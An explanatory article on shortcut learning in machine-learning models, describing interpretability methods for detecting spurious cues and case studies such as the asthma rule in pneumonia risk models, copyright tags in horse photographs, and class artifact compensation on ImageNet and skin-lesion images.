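# Cases where looking inside a model exposed shortcut learning, and what the fixes gained

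## What shortcut learning is and how it is found inside a model

Shortcut learning, which is common in machine learning, occurs when a model relies on a property of the input that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in the conditions where people will use the model. A classifier trained to recognise cows may learn to recognise grass instead, since most photographs of cows show a pasture. The grass is a spurious cue, which many papers call a confounder. A watermark that appears on most pictures of one class is another. Many papers call shortcut learning the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from its questioner.

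*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) attributes a range of such failures to shortcuts, which it defines as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, such as real use. In its smallest example, a three-layer network learned to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new images with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer matched shape. At least three rules fit the training images: the object's shape, the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) and the position. People would choose shape, but nothing in the training data favored it over the other rules.

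### Why ordinary test scores miss it

Developers usually split their data at random, train on one part and test on the other. Every cue then appears in both parts in the same proportion, so a model that relies on a cue does well on the test for the same reason it did well in training.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 photographs, 500 with a horse and 500 without. A photographer's tag appears in the corner of 475 of the horse photographs and 25 of the others. These numbers are invented, but a widely used image collection did have tagged horses. A model that looks only at the tag, and answers "horse" whenever it finds one, classifies 475 photographs in each group correctly, for an accuracy of 95%. It also misses every untagged horse and labels every tagged photograph without a horse as "horse". On a balanced set of photographs without tags, it always answers "no horse" and scores 50%.

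To see the failure in the original test set, someone has to split the score by group. Each group is a combination of class and cue, so there are four: tagged horses, untagged horses, tagged others and untagged others. Average group accuracy is the mean of the four accuracies, weighted equally regardless of group size. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the four. For comparison, another model could recognise horses by their shape and get 90% of every group right.

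| Measure | Model that reads the tag | Model that reads the shape |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy, original test set | 95% | 90% |
| Average group accuracy | 50% | 90% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 0% | 90% |
| Accuracy on a balanced set without tags | 50% | 90% |

A developer who picks the model with the higher ordinary score picks the wrong one. Reported gains can also mislead, because replacing the tag reader with the shape reader lowers the score by five points in one row of the table and raises it by forty or ninety in others.

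Real models show the same gap in milder form. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) pasted photographs of birds onto backgrounds so that waterbirds mostly appeared over water and landbirds mostly over land. A standard image network trained on these pictures scored 97.3% on average on test images, but 60.0% on its worst group. On photographs of celebrities, where the task was to predict hair colour and the shortcut was gender, it scored 94.8% on average and 41.1% on its worst group. Training accuracy did not reveal the problem, because it was at least 99.9% even in the worst group. A large network can memorise the few exceptions in its training data and still apply the shortcut to new ones.

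More data of the same kind does not help much, because, as Geirhos and colleagues point out, systematic biases persist even in very large datasets. Splitting the score by group does help, but it requires labels recording whether the cue is present in each example, and nobody can label a cue they have not thought of. Even with labels, the rare groups may be too small to measure. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) used sets of 1,000 images in which the two rare groups made up 1% each, slightly rarer than in the horse example. The 200 images set aside for choosing between models included only two from each rare group, so the measured accuracy for each of those groups could only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

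The other remedy is an external test, which evaluates the model on data from a source that contributed nothing to training, such as another hospital. Developers can run one without guessing what the cue is. Medical studies often report the result as an AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The tag reader has an AUC of 0.95 on its own test set (counting ties as half) and 0.5 on photographs without tags. But developers can't identify the cue from a fall in AUC, only that something is wrong, and if the new source carries the same cue, the AUC doesn't fall at all. Researchers look inside the model to try to identify the cue directly.

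### Five ways of looking inside

The simplest case is a model whose rules people can read. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying a network's internal workings, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that a rule-based system can present the exact rule it ran. If the horse detector were a list of rules, one line would read "tag present: horse", and anyone reading it could see that the model uses the tag. But only someone who knows the subject can judge whether the tag should count, and in medicine the answer may be far from obvious.

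Neural networks provide no such list, so people use indirect methods. An attribution map gives each part of an input a score that is meant to show how much it contributed to the output. Laid over a photograph, the scores form a heatmap. Some methods compute how much a small change in each pixel would change the output. Another, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts with the output score and passes it back through the network to the pixels, giving each neuron a share in proportion to its contribution. The pixels' shares add up to the original score. For the tag reader, a good map of a tagged horse would highlight the corner with the tag.

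Each heatmap covers only one picture, though, so the heatmap of an untagged horse cannot show that the model relies on tags. Delzer and Bender note that a few clean-looking heatmaps prove little in general, because the cue may be absent from those inputs. Their remedy is spectral relevance analysis, which computes heatmaps for a whole dataset and clusters them, so that a group of pictures the model classifies by the same corner stands out. Heatmaps also work better for cues confined to one part of a picture. A colour cast or a background texture covers the same pixels as the object, so a viewer cannot tell the two apart on a heatmap.

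A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a network's activations, the numbers its internal layers compute on the way to an answer. It predicts some property from them, such as whether the photograph has a tag. Belinkov (2021) reviews the method critically in *Probing Classifiers*. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that probes could recover a property well above chance even when it was random noise with respect to the model's task, because the networks had encoded it incidentally. A failed probe is also only weak evidence that the information is absent, since it may be encoded in a form too complex for a simple classifier to detect.

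Researchers can use a concept direction to measure how sensitive the model's output is to the tag. They collect activations for pictures with and without the tag and fit a flat boundary between the two sets. The direction v perpendicular to that boundary represents "tag present". Both sets should come from the same class. In the horse example, 95% of the tagged pictures show horses and 95% of the untagged ones do not, so a comparison across the whole set would yield a direction that mixes "tag" with "horse". The sensitivity score is the dot product of v and the gradient of the model's "horse" score with respect to the activations. A large positive value means that a small shift in the activations towards "tag" raises the "horse" score. This is better evidence of whether the model uses the tag than a probe's accuracy is. The method still requires labelled examples of the cue, so researchers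 must suspect the tag before they can test for it.

Sparse autoencoders don't have that requirement. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to approximate each vector of activations h as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. This is written h ≈ Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and z holds their weights. Training minimises the reconstruction error ‖h − Dz‖² plus a penalty on the size of z, which drives nearly all entries of z to zero. Researchers call the directions features, and they name each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most. They may find one that fires on copyright tags even if they weren't looking for tags.

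The drawback of autoencoders is that their features are unreliable. According to Barez and colleagues, often fewer than half of the features recur when someone retrains the autoencoder from a different random start, and rare or context-specific features are the least stable. A spurious cue may well be rare, so this instability matters when looking for shortcuts. A feature may also fail to activate on some of the inputs it seems to represent. For example, one that seems to respond to words beginning with S may not activate on "short", because a narrower feature for that word activates instead. A model may therefore rely on a tag even if the autoencoder's dictionary contains no "tag" feature.

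### From a highlighted region to proof of reliance

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested how far to trust heatmaps that seem to show a model using a shortcut, using models whose reliance on shortcuts they had already established. They added a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to hand and knee radiographs and to photographs of dogs, with each cue tied to one class. To find out whether a model relied on a cue, they took images without it that the model assigned to another class, added the cue, and measured the share that moved to the tied class. They classed models scoring above 0.85 as reliant and models scoring below 0.1 for every cue as normal.

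Then they compared the attribution maps with an ideal map that marks only the tag, using a similarity scale where values above 0.75 mean a close match. For dog breeds, the maps of the model that relied on the tag scored 0.71 to 0.88 across four attribution methods, while those of the normal model, which ignored the tag, scored 0.73 to 0.81. The scores differed more on hand radiographs, at 0.65 to 0.81 for the reliant model and 0.46 to 0.61 for the normal one, but the normal model's maps still highlighted the tag even though it did not affect the model's predictions. When the shortcut was background blur, the maps failed completely to reveal it.

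People did not make up for the weakness of the tools. Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment. Without a hint about possible cues, participants who saw explanations of a model that relied on a shortcut gave it a median of 3, and those who saw only its predictions gave it 4. No group clearly rejected it. With the hint, only the group using concept directions did, giving it a median of 2.

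*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) challenged that result, proposing a different measure for the same problem and arguing that some explanation methods may detect unknown cues after all. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) planted five cues in sound recordings, and the classifiers learned four of them. An automated search through the explanations clearly named three of the four and raised no false alarm where the model had learned no shortcut. It could describe the fourth cue, wind, only as "a continuous sound". Wind in a recording is rather like blur in a photograph, diffuse and hard to point at, so the two sets of results are closer than they look. In both, inspection works best with cues that are distinct and easy to name.

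One can settle the argument about heatmaps by changing something and seeing whether the model's answer changes. The simplest thing to change is the input, for example by pasting the tag onto a picture of a dog or cropping it off a picture of a horse. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) does this for text. In a large collection of sentence pairs, the word "never" goes with the label "contradiction" (odds ratio 2.86), but a model trained on the collection may or may not use the word. *UNMASK* therefore has one language model rewrite sentences to remove a suspect pattern while keeping the meaning, has another check the rewrite, and measures whether the classifier's confidence in the associated label falls. The results differed between models trained on the same data. For the classifier BERT, 9 of 10 suspect patterns passed this test, while for RoBERTa, a related model, 6 did. On a sentiment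 task, none did.

Researchers can instead change the model's internal state while it runs. Given a direction w for "tag present", they can subtract that part of the activations h, replacing h with h − (h·w / ‖w‖²)w, and check whether the model stops predicting "horse". They can also add the direction to the activations for a picture without a tag (steering), or copy in the relevant part of the activations from a tagged picture (patching). These tests are stronger than a heatmap or a probe, though Barez and colleagues list ways they can mislead. The subtraction may remove other information along with the tag, or leave some of the tag behind. If the predictions don't change, the model may hold the same information somewhere else.

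### What a case has to show

Published cases vary a good deal in how much of this work anyone did, and some of the most famous stop at the heatmap. Four questions bring out the differences:

1. Did inspection reveal the cue, or had the model already failed a test? After a failed test, inspection supplies the diagnosis, which is useful, but the developers knew they had a problem.
2. Did anyone confirm the model's reliance by changing the input or the model?
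3. What did the developers change: the data, the training loss, the finished model, or nothing?
4. What happened to performance on data without the cue?

The last question matters most commercially, and it leads to an economic argument for legibility, the degree to which people can read how a model reaches its outputs. If reading a model lets its developers find and remove shortcuts, and the repaired model works better in a new hospital or a new market, then developers have a selfish reason to keep their systems legible, regardless of safety concerns or regulators' demands.

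The strength of that reason depends on how large and frequent the gains are, relative to the resources inspection takes. Barez and colleagues list compute, researchers' time, experimental complexity and slower iteration among the burdens of detailed internal analysis, while tests of outputs alone are fast and need few resources. Some correction methods also work without inspection, so less of the gain can be credited to legibility. A customer who compares products on an ordinary benchmark may also see the repair as a loss, as when the shape reader scores 90% and the tag reader 95%. The developer therefore gets paid for the repair only if somebody tests on photographs without tags.

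## Asthma in a pneumonia risk model

In the mid-1990s, a project based at the University of Pittsburgh tried to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that doctors could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. One of its models predicted that patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) described the episode and trained a new, readable model on the same patient records.

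*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) describes those data, which cover 14,199 adults with pneumonia whom 78 American hospitals discharged in 1987 and 1988. Each record contains 46 variables, including age, asthma, blood pressure and X-ray findings, and also shows whether the patient died in hospital. About 11% did. The team trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 of the patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

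### The rule about asthma

One of the eight was a rule learner. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes it in detail. The learner searches the training data for rules of the form "if these conditions hold, predict this outcome". For example, one rule predicts high risk if systolic blood pressure is below 60. When rules make conflicting predictions for a patient, the program adds up the strengths of the rules for each prediction and chooses the one with the larger total. The versions that Cooper and colleagues tested had between 90 and 427 rules, so a whole model was slow to read, but a doctor could understand each rule separately.

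According to Caruana and colleagues, one rule was HasAsthma(x) ⇒ LowerRisk(x). It contradicted medical knowledge but reflected a real pattern in the data. Hospitals usually sent patients with both asthma and pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others. In a talk, *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, Caruana (2017) added that people with asthma often seek care sooner. Neither of the two papers from the 1990s includes the rule, so the story depends on later accounts by Caruana, a co-author of the 1997 study.

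The rule was a shortcut because the records show how patients with asthma fared with hospital care, while a doctor deciding whether to admit them needs to know how they would fare at home. All the patients in the data were treated in hospital, so Cooper and colleagues had to assume that anyone with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home, an assumption that fails for patients with asthma.

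Testing the model on data from other hospitals would probably have missed the problem, since asthma would also be associated with survival at any hospital that rushed such patients to intensive care. Randomly assigning patients to home or hospital would reveal it, but Cooper and colleagues considered such a trial unethical. Whether the asthma cue is spurious also depends on who uses the model. Caruana says the uncorrected model is good for health insurers, who can expect patients with asthma to keep receiving the same care, but needs repair before hospitals use it to decide whom to admit.

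### Why the project did not use the neural network

Caruana and colleagues report that neural networks were the project's most accurate models, but the team judged them too risky for patients and used logistic regression, a simple weighted sum, instead. They reasoned that if the rule learner had picked up the asthma pattern, the networks had "certainly" done so too. By 2017 Caruana had softened this to "probably". The network took all 46 variables as input, so it could have used asthma, but neither account describes a test of whether it did. A simple test would have been to change "yes" to "no" for asthma in the records of patients with asthma and see whether their predicted risk rose.

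The team could have addressed the network's asthma problem by retraining it without the patients with asthma, removing the asthma variable, or relabelling those patients as having died. They ruled the network out because it might have learned other harmful patterns that nobody had found. Caruana and colleagues give pregnancy as a hypothetical example: if pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, a network might learn that pregnancy lowers risk and recommend sending them home. The logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but the team could correct it by changing one weight to zero or to a positive number.

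Choosing logistic regression over the neural network probably reduced accuracy only slightly. Caruana and colleagues reported that the network's AUC on the 14,199 patients was about 0.02 higher. In the 1997 study, death rates among the patients each model predicted would survive differed by at most one percentage point across all eight models.

Caruana and colleagues also mention a much wider gap on a second dataset, where a neural network scored 0.86 and logistic regression scored 0.77. The figures come from *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), which used data on 2,287 patients, some of them treated at home, and predicted severe complications and certain intensive-care admissions as well as deaths. But the rule learner scored 0.851 there, and the difference from the best network's 0.863 was not statistically significant.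 The logistic regression had scored 0.828 when trained on fewer cases, and the researchers suspected that its method of choosing variables had hurt its performance. The wide gap therefore reflects the weakness of one model more than any accuracy lost by using readable models.

The 2005 study estimated that following the network's advice would cut admissions from 59.2% of patients to 42.6% and save about $1.5 billion a year across American emergency departments, in 1994 dollars. The study describes this estimate as preliminary. The estimate again assumes that low-risk patients would do as well at home. The network would have sent 394 of the 686 test patients home, but 132 of those had been treated in hospital, so nobody knows how they would have fared at home. If hospital care kept some of them safe, as with asthma patients, part of the saving would have come from withholding care they needed.

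### A readable model built from curves

The model that Caruana and colleagues trained in 2015 is a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate contribution from each variable, with some two-variable terms included:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here p is the predicted probability of death and β₀ is a baseline. Each fⱼ is a curve showing how one variable raises or lowers the risk, and each fᵢⱼ shows the same for a pair of variables, which can be drawn as a heatmap. The left-hand side is the log odds, so the contributions add up on that scale and the total can be converted back to a probability. The training method builds the curves from many small decision trees, then searches for pairs of variables that explain the remaining errors. It kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs. Together with the 46 curves, that makes 56 terms, few enough for a person to look through.

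The baseline is about −2.2, or a risk of about 10%. The age curve adds −0.27 for patients under 50 and +0.35 at age 86. If every other term were zero, the predicted risk would be 7.8% for a patient under 50 and 13.6% for an 86-year-old. The pair terms capture interactions between two features, which separate curves cannot. For example, among patients with cancer, the predicted risk is highest for the youngest, while among those without cancer it rises with age.

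Caruana and colleagues compared this model with two less readable ones, random forests and LogitBoost, which both combine many decision trees. They also used a second task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Its data had 3,956 variables and covered 195,901 patients for training and 100,823 for testing.

| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, readmission |
|---|---|---|
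| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model, single variables only | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The readable model with pairs came first on pneumonia and nearly tied for first on readmission. Its lead over logistic regression on pneumonia came largely from the detail in its curves. The logistic regression used ranges that doctors had chosen, such as ages 40 to 54, and the additive model lost about 0.01 in AUC when restricted to the same ranges. The table doesn't include a neural network, but a lead of 0.02 over logistic regression would put the earlier network's AUC at about 0.86, level with the readable model.

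This kind of model suits tables of meaningful variables. Caruana says it works less well than deep networks on pixels or speech, where a single input means little to a reader. Researchers still use it, under the name explainable boosting machine, in fields outside medicine such as wind power. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) cautions that the model's explanations are transparent but not necessarily justifiable from expert knowledge of the field.

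### Reading and editing the asthma term

The new model learned the asthma pattern too. Asthma is a yes-or-no variable, so its graph has two levels, and the level for patients with asthma is below zero, which means lower predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues describe repairing the model by either deleting the asthma term or redrawing its graph so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Each term averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one does not bias the predictions overall.

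Even a small term can decide where a patient is treated. Suppose doctors send home anyone with a predicted risk below 1%, and the asthma term is −0.3 (an invented figure). If an asthma patient's baseline and other terms add up to −4.4, the total is −4.7, which corresponds to a predicted risk of 0.9%, and the patient goes home. Deleting the asthma term raises the predicted risk to 1.2%, so the patient stays in hospital.

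Redrawing the asthma term is harder to justify numerically, because the data contain no patients with asthma whom doctors treated at home, so they cannot show how high the line should be. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) suggests instead adding a missing variable that is highly correlated with asthma and retraining the model. The asthma term would then probably show a higher risk without being redrawn.

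Caruana advises against removing asthma from the data before training, because developers then cannot see the problem and find it harder to correct. Other variables can carry some of the same information. Wheezing is also among the 46 variables, and a model trained without asthma might attribute some of the benefit of intensive care to wheezing. If asthma stays in during training, its term can absorb more of the effect, and an editor can then remove that term.

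The model also gave some support to the earlier worry about undiscovered patterns. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both lowered the predicted risk, which the 1990s project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause, earlier and more aggressive care, but called for further investigation before editing those terms. Other oddities came from how hospitals had recorded the data. The heart-rate curve was flat between 40 and 120 because the database stored both normal and unmeasured rates as zero, leaving no values in that range.

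Caruana and colleagues did not report an AUC for a repaired model. A test on the same hospitals' records could not have shown the benefit, since the asthma pattern holds there too. They argued for the repair on clinical grounds, because asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous and a model that treats asthma as protective could send vulnerable people home.

### Physicians as editors

*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) introduces GAM Changer, a tool that lets people without programming skills edit such models. It displays each curve, and the user can select a section and flatten it, smooth it, make it rise steadily or delete its effect. The tool immediately recalculates accuracy and shows which kinds of patients the edit affects. It also keeps a history of edits so that users can reverse any change.

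The team used it on a model trained on the same 14,199 patients, which had an AUC of 0.853 before editing. After discussion with a physician, a researcher removed asthma's effect on the predicted risk. The team called this edit conservative, since one could argue that asthma should raise the risk. The predicted risk also dropped so sharply after age 100 that patients over 100 appeared about as safe as people 30 years younger. The team edited the age curve to give patients over 100 the same risk as slightly younger patients.

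Wang and colleagues report a measured effect only for the age edit, which lowered accuracy on 5,000 patient records by 0.0004. The drop came from two of the 28 patients the edit affected, whom the edited model wrongly predicted would die. The physicians accepted such errors because they feared depriving very old patients of care without good evidence that their risk was lower.

A physician on the team also edited a model that predicts which children need treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model used the records of 26,564 children and had an AUC of 0.865. The predicted risk dipped for temperatures between 103 and 104°F, perhaps because doctors had delayed treatment while they waited to see whether fever medicine worked. The physician flattened the dip so that the model would not underestimate these children's risk. Wang and colleagues wrote that a large hospital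 would adapt the edited model for use, but gave no results from patients.

They also interviewed seven data scientists, most of whom worked in finance or healthcare. One said that smoothing out small bumps and forcing curves to rise or fall steadily had made models more accurate in deployment, but gave no figures. Others had doubts about editing models by hand. One thought it more objective to retrain a model until it learned the expected pattern, and another worried that people could insert whatever relationship they liked.

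A trial could measure how editing a model affects patients without randomly assigning any of them to home care. In 1997, Cooper and colleagues proposed randomising the doctors instead, giving only some of them a model's predictions, and comparing how many patients each group treated at home and how those patients fared. The 2005 study cites a similar controlled trial with 1,743 pneumonia patients, in which giving clinicians a mortality model's output reduced hospital resource use without harming patients. Isolating the value of the asthma repair would require giving some doctors the edited model and others the original, which would be hard to defend now that the flaw is known.

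## Copyright tags in horse photographs

People found the asthma rule by reading it, but an image classifier has no readable rules. Researchers used attribution maps to find one of the best-known shortcuts in such a model, which was trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 images used for years to compare classifiers. Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues (2016), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, found that the classifier recognised some horses by a copyright tag near the bottom-left corner of the photograph. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, tested the finding further and searched for similar cues in other classes.

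About 20% of the horse photographs have the tag, far less than the 95% in the earlier invented example. The tagged photographs came from one horse-themed website. The tag was visible to anyone who looked, but nobody pointed it out for almost a decade.

### Two classifiers with nearly the same score

The model that used the tag was a Fisher-vector classifier, an older design than the deep network. It describes many small patches of a photograph by the edges they contain and measures how these descriptions differ from 256 typical ones. It averages the results over the whole picture and over seven sections, then passes the averages to a linear classifier. It keeps the averages for each section separate, so the classifier can learn that a certain texture at the bottom of the picture indicates a horse. Lapuschkin and colleagues suspect that this design encouraged the shortcut.

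They compared it with a deep network trained first on ImageNet, a much larger collection, and then on PASCAL photographs. ImageNet has classes for zebras and sorrel horses, so the network had probably learned to recognize horses before it was trained on any photographs with the tags.

The scores below are average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks pictures that contain an object above pictures that don't. A perfect score is 100.

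| Class | Fisher-vector classifier | Deep network |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | 80.45 | 81.60 |
| Boat | 70.88 | 77.20 |
| Sheep | 49.58 | 74.04 |
| Bird | 45.90 | 80.77 |
| Mean of all 20 classes | 59.99 | 72.12 |

The Fisher-vector classifier scored 12 points below the deep network on average but only about one point below it on horses. In hindsight, this near-tie was only a weak clue, because the two models also scored within a point of each other on chairs and sofas. The heatmaps were stronger evidence. For a tagged photograph, the deep network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher-vector classifier's highlighted the corner with the tag.

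The researchers then edited the tag out of a horse photograph. The Fisher-vector classifier no longer detected a horse, while the deep network's output hardly changed. They also pasted the tag into a picture of a sports car on a green meadow, and the Fisher-vector classifier, which had correctly found no horse in the original, now detected one. Across the test set, the Fisher-vector classifier detected a considerably larger share of tagged horses than of untagged ones, while the deep network showed little difference.

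Neither paper tests the classifier with all the tags removed, so how much its score would drop is unknown. The tag cannot account for most of the score of 80.45, because four-fifths of the horse photographs don't have one. Many of the untagged photographs show riding competitions, where the classifier relied on hurdles. Nobody repaired the classifier. *Analyzing Classifiers* recommends choosing another model in such cases, or adding data that makes the tag useless. Here a developer would have chosen the deep network anyway, since it scored higher on nearly every class.

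The classifier also recognised boats mainly by the water beneath them, and it labelled a shipwreck on land as an aeroplane. To measure this kind of reliance, *Analyzing Classifiers* divides the average relevance of pixels outside the box drawn around an object by the average inside it. The ratio for boats was 1.08 for the Fisher-vector classifier and 0.28 for the deep network. For horses, the Fisher-vector classifier's ratio was 0.40, close to its ratios for cows and trains, so an average over the whole class would not have revealed its reliance on a small tag found in a fifth of the pictures.

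### How layer-wise relevance propagation divides a score

The heatmaps came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), introduced earlier, which passes the model's score back to the pixels. Each neuron j adds up its inputs xᵢ, multiplied by weights wᵢⱼ, so input i contributes zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ. If neuron j has relevance Rⱼ, LRP divides Rⱼ among the inputs in proportion to their contributions. An input that feeds several neurons collects a share from each:

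Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ

A tiny example network has two pixels, two neurons and one output. One pixel belongs to the tag and the other to the horse, and both have the value 1. Neuron A computes 3 × tag + 1 × horse = 4. Neuron B computes 1 × tag + 1 × horse = 2. The "horse" score is 2A + B = 10.

1. A contributed 8 to the score and B contributed 2, so their relevances are 8 and 2.
2. The tag pixel supplied three-quarters of A's input, so it receives 6 of A's 8. The horse pixel receives the other 2.
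3. The two pixels contributed equally to B, so each receives 1.
4. The tag pixel ends up with 7 and the horse pixel with 3, which add up to the original 10.

A heatmap of this picture would show the tag more than twice as bright as the horse.

Negative contributions can make the relevances grow without limit, because the formula divides by the sum of the contributions, which approaches zero as they come closer to cancelling. For example, if a neuron with relevance 1 receives contributions of +5 and −4, the sum is 1 and the inputs get relevances of +5 and −4. One variant, the ε rule, adds a small constant to the denominator. With a constant of 1, the relevances fall to 2.5 and −2, but half of the neuron's relevance is lost. The αβ rule treats the positive and negative contributions separately. In its usual setting, the inputs with positive contributions share twice the neuron's relevance and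 those with negative contributions share the negative of it, which gives 2 and −1 here.

Lapuschkin and colleagues used the ε rule for most of the Fisher-vector classifier and the αβ rule for the deep network. The Fisher-vector classifier works on patches, so the last step spreads each patch's relevance evenly over its pixels, which blurs the heatmap.

*Analyzing Classifiers* tested the heatmaps by replacing parts of each picture with random content, starting with the parts the heatmaps marked as most relevant. The Fisher-vector classifier's score fell faster than when the parts were replaced in random order. This is a weak test, because a method that simply picked out conspicuous parts of the picture might also do better than random order.

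### Sorting heatmaps into strategies

Lapuschkin and colleagues also developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), the method of clustering heatmaps mentioned earlier. It has four steps:

1. Compute a heatmap for every photograph in the class.
2. Shrink each heatmap to the same small grid, such as 20 by 20.
3. Link each heatmap to the few that most resemble it, and record the links in a matrix W, with 1 for a link and 0 for none.
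4. Compute the eigenvalues of L = D − W, where D is a diagonal matrix holding each heatmap's number of links. The number of eigenvalues close to zero indicates the number of groups.

For example, if the first two of four heatmaps resemble each other and so do the last two, W links 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, and the eigenvalues of L are 0, 0, 2 and 2. The two zeros mean there are two separate groups. Real groups usually have a few links between them, so their eigenvalues are only close to zero, and the analyst looks for where the values jump. A person then looks at examples from each group and decides whether the model has a good reason to treat them alike.

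SpRAy found four groups among the Fisher-vector classifier's heatmaps for horse photographs. The heatmaps highlighted a horse and rider in one group, hurdles and other riding equipment in another, and the copyright tag in the remaining two, one for portrait photographs and one for landscape. The same analysis produced only one main group when applied to the photographs themselves or to the deep network's heatmaps. The researchers already knew about the tag, so this tested whether SpRAy could recover a known cue.

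The deep network, which had seemed sound, turned out to use a new shortcut for the aeroplane class. The network accepts only square pictures, so the developers had filled the space above and below wide photographs by repeating the edge pixels. For a plane in flight, this produces smooth bands of blue, which one group of heatmaps highlighted. The researchers had missed this shortcut when they earlier looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand.

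Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed the cue by filling the space differently. Random noise lowered the "aeroplane" score the most, but mirrored image content lowered it too. In pictures without aeroplanes, sky-blue bands raised the score, more so at the top and bottom than at the sides. They warn that such a network could raise many false alarms if someone pointed a camera at an empty sky. But they did not retrain it, and they note that it relied mainly on the aeroplanes themselves. *Software for dataset-wide XAI* describes packages that now automate most of the SpRAy workflow, though someone still has to interpret the groups.

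### Two ways to remove a cue

In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) applied SpRAy to ImageNet using VGG-16, a widely used network that developers often adapt to their own tasks, and then corrected the model. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, too many to examine one by one, so they ranked the classes by how clearly each class's heatmaps fell into separate groups.

The search found a watermark in Chinese characters on pictures of cartons, another watermark on pictures of garbage trucks, and a jigsaw pattern printed over pictures labelled "jigsaw puzzle". Photographs of stoles, a kind of shawl, often included a mannequin's head. The ranking was useful, but the results still required judgement. For swimming trunks, the two most distinct groups were ordinary pictures of trunks, and only the third showed a suspicious cue, men's bare upper bodies.

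Their corrections are called class artifact compensation, or ClArC. The augmentative version adds the cue to pictures from every class and continues training. If cartons, dogs and teapots all carry the watermark, it no longer predicts "carton", so the model has to rely on other features. Developers can paste a cue with a fixed appearance directly into the pictures. For one that varies, such as a mannequin's head, they can instead add its concept direction to the activations and retrain only the later layers.

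The projective version needs no retraining. It replaces the activations h at one layer with

h′ = (I − vvᵀ)h + vvᵀz

where I is the identity matrix, v is the concept direction scaled to length 1, and z is the average activation for pictures without the cue. The first term is the same subtraction that researchers use to test whether a model relies on a cue. The second puts back the amount of v that is normal for clean pictures, because removing it altogether could leave the model with activations unlike any it saw in training. If h = (3, 5), v = (1, 0) and z = (1, 4), the result is (1, 5). The first number returns to its normal level and the second stays as it was.

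Anders and colleagues first tested the augmentative version on handwritten digits, planting a cue by colouring 20% of the examples of one digit. Models trained on this data scored about 99% on ordinary test images, but when every test image had that colour, some fell to 10%, the accuracy expected from guessing. After the correction, all of them scored nearly as well on the coloured images as on the ordinary ones.

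Results on ImageNet varied more. The researchers used 100 of its classes to compare corrected models with models that had received the same extra training without the added cue. When the jigsaw pattern was pasted over every test picture, the uncorrected model's accuracy fell sharply, while the corrected model reached about 50%. The correction also helped clearly with the Chinese watermark on cartons and slightly with the mannequin heads. It made little difference for the garbage-truck watermark, mainly because that watermark had little effect on either model. Accuracy on the original test pictures did not visibly decline in any case.

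They also tested the projective version on skin images from the ISIC 2019 collection. Colourful band-aids appear in some photographs of melanocytic nevi, which are harmless moles, but in no other class. A model that takes a band-aid as a sign of a harmless mole could miss a cancer next to one. The network was 82.15% accurate on images held back from training.

To test the projection, Anders and colleagues added the cue's concept direction to the activations for every picture, then applied the correction. The table gives average outputs at one intermediate layer. The ImageNet outputs are scores scaled to a maximum of 1, and the skin image outputs are probabilities. The second skin row starts at 0.51 because about half of the images show such moles.

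| Output | Unchanged | Cue direction added | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, correct class | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| ImageNet, "stole" | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| Skin images, correct class | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| Skin images, "harmless mole" | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

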